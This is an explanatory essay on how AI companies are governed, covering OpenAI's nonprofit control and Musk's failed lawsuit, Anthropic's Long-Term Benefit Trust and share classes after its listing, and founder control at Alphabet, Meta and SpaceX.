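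The two boards remain almost identical. The Foundation added Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. He and Kolter are the only two of its 11 directors who do not also sit on the PBC's board. Removing the PBC's directors would take a majority of six, so at least four votes would have to come from people who sit on the PBC's board themselves. Shared directors know more about the business than outsiders would, but they are unlikely to act as a check on themselves.

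Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card*, compiled by critics in October 2026, cites a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held shares. OpenAI signed it about two months after the agreements. Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Weiss had warned that such side interests weaken a profit cap, because people can gain from a startup's growth without owning its shares. They can also weaken a mission-only rule. The agreement requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent but lets that board decide who qualifies.

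The *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It calls Christiano's appointment a public relations move. It also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission statement, although the agreements left the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation unchanged.

Shortly before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 commitments. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight. It rated three as "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only rule, the resources for the Foundation, and the independence of the PBC's directors. It judged one partly met and another uncertain. The remaining two, the second separate director and the first annual report, were not yet due. The coalition had to presume so much because OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee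 its approval right, or the agreement on the Foundation's staff and resources. Bonta's office may know more from its meetings with the company.

### Why Musk's lawsuit failed

Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued in 2024. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. Michigan Public (2026) reported that if he had won, the court could have ordered the defendants to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit business.

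The case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire*. OpenAI argued that he was far too late, since his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps. Daily Journal reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to end the case early because the dates were a question of fact for the jury.

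On 18 May 2026, nine jurors unanimously sided with OpenAI in Musk's suit over its for-profit restructuring, after deliberating for less than two hours. The verdict was advisory (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The jury never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, and the verdict didn't settle whether Musk was entitled to sue. OpenAI's lawyer had argued that Musk gave his money without conditions, so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce". The outcome shows how easily a donor's suit can fail for reasons unrelated to the charity's mission, such as the terms of the gift or what the donor knew and when. It doesn't establish that donors cannot enforce that mission. Donors may also have interests of their own. Musk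 owned a competitor, and OpenAI argued that he had tried to hire away OpenAI's staff to build it.

Attorneys general can bring a claim without relying on a gift, because they represent the beneficiaries. Jennings and Bonta also have commitments from 2025, so if OpenAI broke one now, they could bring a claim over the recent breach without having to argue about what happened in 2019. But the public has to rely on these two officials to notice a breach and act on it.

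Musk's suit put OpenAI's directors under oath in public, which the agreements had not done. Kolter's account of the delays, Taylor's description of the nonprofit, and details of executives' outside investments all come from the trial.

### The planned stock market listing

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing (Associated Press, *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’*, 2026). It had not chosen a date and told Verdict that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". Later that month, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman might wait until 2027 in the hope of a $1 trillion valuation. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026).

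In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 IPO for a different reason, saying it would be an ill-advised moment "given everything happening with safety" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Alarm about AI safety was intense that week. But talk of a delay had begun in June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so safety was at most an additional reason.

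By November OpenAI was seeking about $30 billion from private investors at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, partly in case the listing slipped (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). On 8 December Brockman called 2027 the "most likely" year for the listing. OpenAI was then on course to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, compared with the $25 billion it had planned, and its revenue had been roughly flat for two months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*). To keep spending at this rate, OpenAI must keep its investors willing to fund it, regardless of who appoints its directors.

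The attorneys general may have less influence over the listing than they had over the restructuring. A listing that leaves the Class N rights unchanged does not require 21 days' notice to Bonta, though Jennings is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contract will survive. Bracy's coalition of more than 50 organisations has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock markets, to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks.

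A listing would also let more shareholders sue over how the PBC's directors carry out their balancing duty, because the ownership threshold for suing is far lower at a listed company. Many of those shareholders would be more likely to complain of too much caution than too little.

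## Anthropic's trust and its stock market listing

Anthropic went public before OpenAI, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Few other public benefit corporations (PBCs) have listed shares, and all of those are far smaller than Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

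The new shareholders got almost no say over who runs the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven co-founders control the election of the other three. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who gets to say no when safety and commercial interests conflict. The trust's directors can outvote the founders' directors, but the founders may be able to overrule the trust if employees side with them.

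### The trust as designed in 2023

Anthropic's founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and saw that few laws or norms yet restrained the companies building it. They also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led in technology and sales, which required investors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the solution, which the three helped to design while working as Anthropic's outside lawyers.

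The LTBT is a purpose trust, which under Delaware law pursues an aim rather than serving particular beneficiaries as most trusts do. It shares the company's aim of combining profit with the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit and with the interests of the people the company affects. The trustees therefore have to balance these goals, much as a PBC's directors do. A trustee who ignored profit altogether would depart from the trust's purpose.

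The trust has seats for five voting trustees. Anthropic chose the first group, and sitting trustees choose new ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year and are renewable, so trustees regularly decide whether to keep one another. Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) noted when Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. This reduces conflicts of interest, but it also means trustees gain nothing financially from doing the job well.

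The trust's main power is to elect directors, which Anthropic phased in as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. The trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three. Anthropic later enlarged the board to seven directors. Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of them, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

Anthropic must also give the trustees advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter in force before the listing: the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of most of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to raise the matter with the directors they elected, who can vote against it, or to replace directors who won't, but it does not give the trustees a veto.

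The LTBT's trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. In 2023, OpenAI's directors complained that the chief executive told them too little. The LTBT's trustees at least have a written right to request information, but they still need to know what to request.

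The design let the trustees amend the trust jointly with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also amend it without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe that protects stockholders. They explain that the required supermajority grows over time because commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful.

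### Five classes of shares

When it went public, Anthropic kept the trust and gave the founders a new block of votes. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders, among others | One per share on general matters, together 49.9 percent of the total | Yes |
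| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The LTBT, which holds one share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | The founders' company, which holds one share | 50.1 percent of the total on general matters, including the election of the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

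Class A is the stock the public can buy. Class N gives business partners the same claim on profits without the votes, and it generally becomes Class A when they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon and Google, which also supply Anthropic with computing power, together own about 28 percent of the company and hold Class N.

The founders' votes come from a single Class F share held by a limited liability company. Its initial members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before.

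Neither issuing more shares nor giving shares away dilutes Class F. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder also owned about 240 million Class A shares. Those shares are worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion at that price, but the founders' company would still have 50.1 percent of the general vote.

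Outside shareholders can decide a general vote only if the founders disagree. When most founders cannot agree on a position, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60 percent of Class A votes favour a proposal, 60 percent of Class F votes count in favour too, and it passes. Class F disappears once fewer than three founders have belonged to the company for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would make a hostile takeover harder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

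The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trustees choose new trustees themselves, but they must notify the committee before making an appointment, so a founder learns in advance who may join the body that is supposed to check the founders.

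*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) notes that one of the trust's four board seats carries additional approval requirements. Employees, who hold Class E stock, can be given a vote on appointing or removing the director in that seat. Without it, the trust would fully control three of the seven seats, the same number as the founders.

### Four votes against three

Suppose Anthropic is about to release a model, and tests suggest that it would help criminals attack hospitals. The trust's four directors vote to stop the release, while the three directors elected with the founders' votes want to proceed. The four are a majority, so the company must hold the model back. If the chief executive released it anyway, the same four directors could dismiss him.

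The founders' 50.1 percent would not help them immediately. Shareholders do not vote on product releases, and the Class F share carries no power to elect or remove the trust's directors. The trust cannot replace the three directors on the other side. To reverse the decision, the founders need one of the trust's four directors to change their mind or leave.

The simplest way is for the founders to persuade the part-time directors, who know less about the model than they do. The founders might show that the model is less dangerous than the tests indicated, or offer to release a restricted version. They could also ask the trustees to replace a director, but the trustees would be free to refuse.

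The seat subject to additional approval gives the founders another way to win a board vote. If an employee vote removed its occupant and the seat stayed empty, the board would split three to three. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, Dario Amodei could break the tie in favor of the release. If the seat instead went to someone who agreed with the founders, they would win four to three.

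This arithmetic may explain why Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they keep their special share, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Much depends on who can call an employee vote, how quickly it would take place and who would fill the seat afterwards. A quick vote could undo the board's decision within days, while a slow one might leave the model unreleased for three months.

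The four directors might also never get to vote. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) explains that Anthropic's filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but the trust can generally do so only through the directors it elects. Under Anthropic's own scaling policy, the chief executive and a designated officer normally decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so someone has to bring the dispute to the board in time for the directors to vote. The most likely people to do so are the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed Narasimhan and apparently Liddell.

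Sharma thinks investors should ask how Anthropic would resolve a disagreement among management, the board and the trust, and who makes sure the required approvals come before a release. Sharma recommends that AI companies settle in advance who can order a pause, what must change before work restarts and what happens to managers who ignore the order. Boards should also have the finance chief work out what a 90-day delay would cost, because a right to stop a release is of little use if using it would leave the company unable to pay for computing power it has already reserved.

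### Ben & Jerry's and the case for a kill switch

Skeptics usually expect mission guardians to do too little to restrain a company. Guardians earn nothing by defending the mission, and founders, investors and employees with shares press them to give way. Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians may also do too much, because they do not answer to investors and lose no money when they make an expensive mistake. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

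When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let a group of independent directors choose their own successors and override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disagreements privately. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

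Several American states sold their holdings in Unilever, consumers organised boycotts in response, and an activist investor intervened. The directors and Unilever fought each other in court. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and according to Fried and Reiter, the company lost far more market value than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. The following year Unilever overrode the directors and ensured that the licensee could keep selling the ice cream indefinitely, both in Israel and in the territories Israel controls. The directors had tried to end those sales, which they considered contrary to their mission, but their attempt led Unilever to make the sales permanent. Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025.

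Fried and Reiter call the danger of harming both investors and the mission "Ben & Jerry's risk", and see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Altman. Their remedy is a kill switch, a rule that lets investors remove the guardians. They say Anthropic's arrangement could let a supermajority of stockholders end the trust and remove the directors it had elected. They expect this to deter the trustees from reckless action, and to limit the damage if it doesn't.

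The argument is plausible, but its evidence consists of two cases, and both can be read differently. Fried and Reiter describe the guardians at both companies as fully insulated from investors, but Unilever got its way within a year, and OpenAI's directors gave in after four days. The guardians had formal control, while others controlled the licence, the staff or the computing power. A kill switch would have let investors remove the guardians sooner, but it would not have made them more competent, and it would not obviously have helped the mission in either case.

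The Ben & Jerry's directors were also fighting over where to sell ice cream, so nobody outside the dispute faced a catastrophe if they lost. It is much more dangerous for guardians to do too little at a company whose product might cause a catastrophe.

### Whether a removable guardian can resist investors

The objection to a kill switch is that it gives investors power over a trust that is meant to resist them. Investors might never need to use it, because trustees could avoid making a costly decision if they knew it would end the trust.

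Suppose, for example, that abolishing the trust would cost investors $20 billion because some employees and customers would leave. The trustees' directors could then impose a delay that costs $5 billion without giving investors a financial reason to abolish the trust. If the delay cost $60 billion, investors would be better off abolishing it. The kill switch therefore limits the costs the trust can impose to about $20 billion. The limit would be lower if investors expected one delay to lead to others, and higher if thousands of scattered shareholders found it hard to organise.

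Fried and Reiter would regard that limit as the purpose of the kill switch. The limit is useful if the most expensive delays are usually mistakes, but harmful if they are sometimes necessary. For example, a delay that cost $60 billion but removed a 1 percent chance of $10 trillion in damage would benefit society, yet investors would still have a financial reason to end the trust. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

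A company can reduce this problem without making its trustees impossible to remove. It could require a waiting period before a vote to end the trust took effect, so that a dangerous release could not immediately follow the vote. It could let investors remove individual trustees for misconduct but not for decisions the investors disliked. Or it could raise the required supermajority, as Anthropic's 2023 design did over time. But each change would also make it harder for investors to remove trustees who were wrong.

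### Who can end the trust after the listing

Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic gave its founders 50.1 percent of the general vote, a change that may have altered who can use the kill switch. Their summary does not state the supermajority required to use it. It matters just as much which shares count toward that supermajority.

With an illustrative threshold of 75 percent, the founders could end the trust with their 50.1 percent plus about half of the Class A votes, if the Class F share counts. Outside shareholders, with at most 49.9 percent, could never end it without the founders. If Class F does not count, investors could in principle end the trust over the founders' objections, though the founders' own Class A shares, about a tenth of the company's stock, would make that harder. Business partners with Class N shares could have a say only if the law or the trust's rules gave them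 one.

The first arrangement would largely resolve the worry about investors, because the founders could protect the trust from them. But the trust would then depend on the founders, whose decisions it is also supposed to check. If the founders can remove the trust with the help of friendly shareholders, they have given up less influence than the trust's majority on the board suggests.

Mowshowitz's reading suggests a different alliance, between the founders and the employees. Employees could use their vote to defend a cautious director whom the founders wanted to remove, but they could also side with the executives against the board, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Anthropic's employees would have a legal say over one seat, which could decide who has the majority, so they would not have to risk their jobs by threatening to resign, as OpenAI's staff did.

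According to KSL, Anthropic's filing also covers what would happen if Class T, the trust's special share, ceased to exist or passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but no independent body could replace them if they did so carelessly, and shareholders would struggle to win a lawsuit over how the directors had balanced their duties.

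Lawsuits to enforce the trust agreement follow different rules. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can each sue. Sharma reports that other shareholders must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant votes, alone or as a group, for at least a year beforehand and until the case ends. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share. At a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, 10 percent of the Class A shares would be worth tens of billions of dollars. By comparison, $2 million of stock is enough to sue a listed PBC's directors over their balancing duty.

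If the trustees neglected the mission, few people could sue them. The founders might not want to, and an index fund with enough shares to sue would have little to gain. The public has no right to enforce the trust agreement, and no state attorney general has a role in it like the one Jennings and Bonta have at OpenAI.

### The trust's record

Most of the trust's publicly known work consists of appointments, which it has sometimes been slow to make. In February 2026 it gained the right to elect four directors, but it seems to have had all four in place only from mid-April, when it appointed Narasimhan, until May, when Jay Kreps stepped down. Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops urged the trustees to fill it. The trust's other three directors were Narasimhan, Liddell and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

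During those months, the trust had chosen three directors and shareholders had elected three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trustees had the right to choose a majority of the board but had not used it. If the disagreement over a dangerous model had come up that summer, Amodei could have settled it.

The trust has also had vacancies. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported the newest member's arrival five days before Anthropic filed for its listing. Stubbs joined Bernanke; Neil "Buddy" Shah, the trust's chair and head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; and Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The fifth seat was empty, and with four trustees a vote can end in a tie.

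Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz considers them a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four became known for AI safety research, although Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on national security. The trustees' job is to choose directors, which requires good judgment of people more than an ability to evaluate models. But someone has to notice when the directors are accepting a weak safety case, and the trustees may miss this without technical advice.

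Anthropic presented the trust as a safeguard, but for three years outsiders could not check how much power it had. Anthropic kept the trust agreement private, so they could not tell how large a majority of stockholders could override the trust. loops also pointed to an unpublished voting agreement that might have limited which directors the trust could choose, and argued that a company with Anthropic's stated purpose should publish both documents. Anthropic might have had ordinary commercial reasons for keeping them confidential.

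The listing partly changed that. Anthropic included the trust agreement in its filing of 26 October 2026, which gave investors a little over three weeks to read it before they could buy shares.

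## Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general vote, but a trust elects most of the directors. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX (which bought Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026), the founders can choose the directors, and no trust or similar body charged with protecting the company's mission can overrule them.

### How a small stake becomes a majority

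All three companies have dual-class shares, a structure in which some shares carry more votes than others. The founders keep shares with ten votes each, and the public buys shares with one. Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder owns 13 of them, all with ten votes. The founder casts 130 votes and everyone else casts 87, so the founder has 60 percent of the total. A resolution that every other shareholder supports gets 40 percent and fails. In general, a founder who owns a fraction x of the shares, all with ten votes, controls

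10x / (1 + 9x)

of the votes. This exceeds one half once x is more than 1/11, so a founder can sell down to just over 9 percent of a company and still outvote everyone else combined.

Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is close to the example. He holds about 13.5 percent of the shares and 60.8 percent of the votes, according to the share counts in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026).

At Alphabet, Larry Page has 27.4 percent of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3 percent, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Together they have a majority, but either could lose a vote if the other sided with outside shareholders. Alphabet also has a third class of shares, which carry no votes and make up 45 percent of the total. It pays its employees in these shares. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), this dilutes everyone's claim on profits each year without reducing the founders'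 votes. Brin owns about 360 million non-voting shares, according to Alphabet's *SEC Form 4* (2026), which brings his total stake to about 6 percent of the company.

Musk has the most control of the four. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Two Things SpaceX Just Admitted Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reported from the company's filing that he held 85.1 percent of the votes before SpaceX offered shares to the public. In a letter described by Fortune (2026), investors who objected to the structure said he held 79 percent of the votes with 42 percent of the equity. Selling shares to the public reduces his voting control only slightly. On the filing's numbers, a billion new one-vote shares would lower his share of the votes to about 84 percent.

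### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders tried to create a mission guardian inside a company controlled by other founders. Google bought the London AI laboratory in 2014 for more than $500 million. DeepMind could have stayed independent, but Google offered computing power and cash, and the founders negotiated conditions before selling. According to 9to5Google, which drew on an article in *1843* magazine, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's technology on its own. An ethics board would have sole control of any AGI DeepMind built. The companies kept the board's membership secret, though DeepMind's three founders were rumoured to be on it.

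The agreement sounds stronger than anything at OpenAI or Anthropic, but the ethics board would gain control over AGI only once DeepMind had built it. Until then, Google owned the laboratory, paid its staff and ran its computers. People disagree about what counts as AGI, and no outsider could check how the agreement defined it or who would settle a dispute.

DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for more independence. They proposed a partial spin-off and a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single corporation should control such powerful AI, according to The Verge Today's summary of reporting by Parmy Olson in The Wall Street Journal. Google ended the talks in April 2021. It had bought DeepMind and was still covering its losses, and it told the founders that independence made no sense after so much spending. Singh (2021) reported in *What's going on at Google's AI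 unit called DeepMind* that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

Google's objection was reasonable for an owner. DeepMind's founders had bargained from their strongest position before the sale, when they could still refuse to sell. Afterwards they could only ask for independence or leave. A nonprofit DeepMind would still have needed Google's money and computers, so legal independence might have given it no more real control than OpenAI's board had in 2023. The company turned DeepMind down even though Page and Brin had enough votes to protect Alphabet's managers from any shareholder revolt over the cost.

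DeepMind's autonomy now depends on Alphabet's management. In August 2026, Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* quoted staff who felt that work was moving to Google's headquarters in California. An engineer said the company had slowly been moving reporting lines away from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. Several prominent researchers had left for Anthropic, in which Alphabet has invested. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior executives. Both accounts could be true, since Alphabet can grant autonomy and later withdraw it.

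Hassabis had also sold DeepMind on condition that the military would not use its technology in certain ways. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* describes how Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, resigned after failing to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons.

### Shareholder votes on AI

Shareholders of a listed company can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting, usually to request a report from the board. The board can ignore a proposal even if it passes. At Meta and Alphabet, no proposal can pass without the founders' support, so how the other shareholders voted is more informative than whether it passed.

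Neither company publishes how shareholders other than its founders voted, but this can be estimated by assuming that the founders followed the board's advice. In 2026 Meta's shareholders voted on a proposal for a report on the risks of using improperly obtained data to train AI. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) records 504 million votes for it and 4,447 million against, which is 10.2 percent support. *Meta AGM Results* subtracts Zuckerberg's 3,419 million votes from those against, which leaves 1,028 million and puts support among the other shareholders at 32.9 percent.

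The table lists the main AI proposals since 2024. Meta's 2025 figures come from applying the same calculation to its *Form 8-K* (2025), with all ten-vote shares removed.

| Company and year | Subject of the proposal | Support among all votes, % | Support among outside votes, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | Misinformation from generative AI | about 17 | 53 to 56 |
| Meta, 2025 | Data used for AI | 9.9 | 32 |
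| Meta, 2026 | Data used for AI | 10.2 | 32.9 |
| Meta, 2026 | Data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6 | 21.3 |
| Alphabet, 2024 | Misinformation from generative AI | – | 45.7 |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Data used for AI | 12.3 | – |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Data used for AI | 12.2 | 37.6 |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Misinformation from generative AI | 9.3 | 28.6 |
| Alphabet, 2026 | The board's oversight of AI | 3.7 | 11.5 |

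The Illinois State Treasurer's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) estimates outside support in Meta's 2024 vote at 53.4 percent. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) puts it at 56.3 percent, after also excluding a small group of other insiders. The total of 17 percent assumes about as many outsiders voted as in 2025.

That 2024 proposal is the only one in the table that Zuckerberg's votes clearly defeated. The rest would have failed under one share, one vote, so these results don't show that founders are holding back a majority of investors who want more caution about AI. The proposals were about data, privacy, misinformation and the duties of a board committee, and none was about delaying a dangerous model. Outside shareholders care much more about the voting structure itself. In 2026 about 85 percent of them at Meta and 96 percent at Alphabet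 supported ending it.

The votes may still have some influence. Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The committee met once that year, and in 2026 Alphabet cited it as a reason to reject the proposal on board oversight of AI. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats that proposal as the only one that arguably influenced the company, although Alphabet created the committee before the vote and may have wanted it anyway.

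Founders' votes can also keep a subject off later ballots. Under federal rules, a company may exclude a repeat proposal if it won less than 5 percent of the vote the first time. The oversight proposal won 11.5 percent of outside votes but only 3.7 percent of the total, so Alphabet can exclude it from the ballot for now.

The Treasurer, who invests in Meta for a college savings fund, wants the company to publish voting results for each class of shares. Meta's board replied that its existing disclosures were enough. In 2026, the proposal won about 65 percent of outside votes but failed with 20 percent of the total vote.

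### xAI's change of legal form

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company. A month later it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's counterpart to the public benefit corporation (PBC), and promised "a material positive impact on society and the environment". In May 2024 it amended its charter again to give up that status, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

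xAI made no announcement. From November 2024, when it joined Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, until May 2025, it went on describing itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation. The news came out that August. Meanwhile Fan and Nguyen, writing in spring 2025, grouped xAI with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose structures reflected concern about AI safety.

It is hard to say whether the change affected how xAI built its models. A benefit corporation's duties are difficult to enforce, and xAI had kept them for only 13 months. The ease of the change is more significant. xAI had no parent charity or trustees who could object, whereas a charity owned OpenAI's business, so OpenAI could not restructure until two attorneys general had decided not to oppose the plan.

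When SpaceX bought xAI, the AI business became part of a company that also launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite network. People who buy SpaceX shares for the satellites therefore also help fund AI, and they have almost no say in either business. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a preliminary prospectus for its listing, Musk can elect the entire board. Holders of ten-vote shares elect a bare majority of the directors, all shareholders elect the rest, and Musk has most of the votes in both elections.

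SpaceX's directors also lack the power to fire the chief executive, which OpenAI's directors used against Altman. Only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he owns 93.6 percent of those shares, so he can be fired only if he votes against himself, as investors noted in their letter. Lucian Bebchuk, a law professor at Harvard, called this arrangement "not common", since boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

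### Betting on the founder

Defenders of dual-class shares argue that founders who can't be voted out can plan for the long term. Meta's board makes this case every year when it opposes equal voting. The argument also applies to safety. Suppose Zuckerberg decided to hold back a model for six months, and this cost Meta $10 billion. No activist investor could overrule him or replace him with someone who would release it. His stake would fall by about $1.35 billion, and the other shareholders would bear the remaining $8.65 billion.

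The arrangement doesn't seem to keep investors away. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41 percent of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, up from about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with dual-class shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control causes better returns, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes. A high share price is also poor evidence of safety when most of the harm from an accident would fall on people who own no shares.

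The same security protects a founder who doesn't care about safety or who judges it badly. If Zuckerberg wanted to release the model at once, worried directors could argue or resign, but they could not outvote him for long because he could replace them. On Goshen and Squire's account, founder control reduces the harm from interference by ill-informed shareholders and increases the harm from a founder's own mistakes and conflicts of interest.

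Musk's age adds to the risk of leaving him in control of SpaceX. He turned 55 in June 2026, and *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) asks how his admirers can be sure that he will still be the right leader at 74 or 84. If he died or became incapacitated, his votes would presumably pass to his heirs or to whoever manages his trusts, and the prospectus doesn't name them. Someone who trusts Musk with advanced AI is therefore also trusting these unnamed successors.

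A founder who wanted to put safety first could bind himself and his heirs, for example by giving a trust the right to elect some directors, as Anthropic did. No founder at these three companies has done this, so outsiders must rely on the founders' intentions, though this doesn't show that the founders are careless.

### What outsiders can still do

Public votes can embarrass individual directors. John Elkann attended only about 70 percent of Meta's board and committee meetings in 2025, and at the company's 2026 meeting he won an estimated 44.6 percent of outside votes. Zuckerberg's votes raised Elkann's total to 82.7 percent. Elkann would have kept his seat anyway, because he ran unopposed and Meta's directors don't need a majority to be elected. Directors with reputations to protect elsewhere may dislike such results, though a founder can find other people to serve.

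Shareholders can also sue. Delaware's Caremark duty, named after a 1996 case, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal and safety problems to them, and to act on its warnings. Such suits rarely succeed, because plaintiffs have to show bad faith, not just carelessness. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Food safety was the company's most important risk, and the plaintiff alleged that the board had no committee or regular procedure for monitoring it.

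An AI company's board that never asked about dangerous capabilities might be in a similar position. A board that received careful reports but still approved a reckless release would be much safer from a lawsuit, if the release was legal. The duty is mainly to obey the law and stay informed, so it gets stronger when legislators pass safety rules. Any damages normally go to the company, not to members of the public who were harmed.

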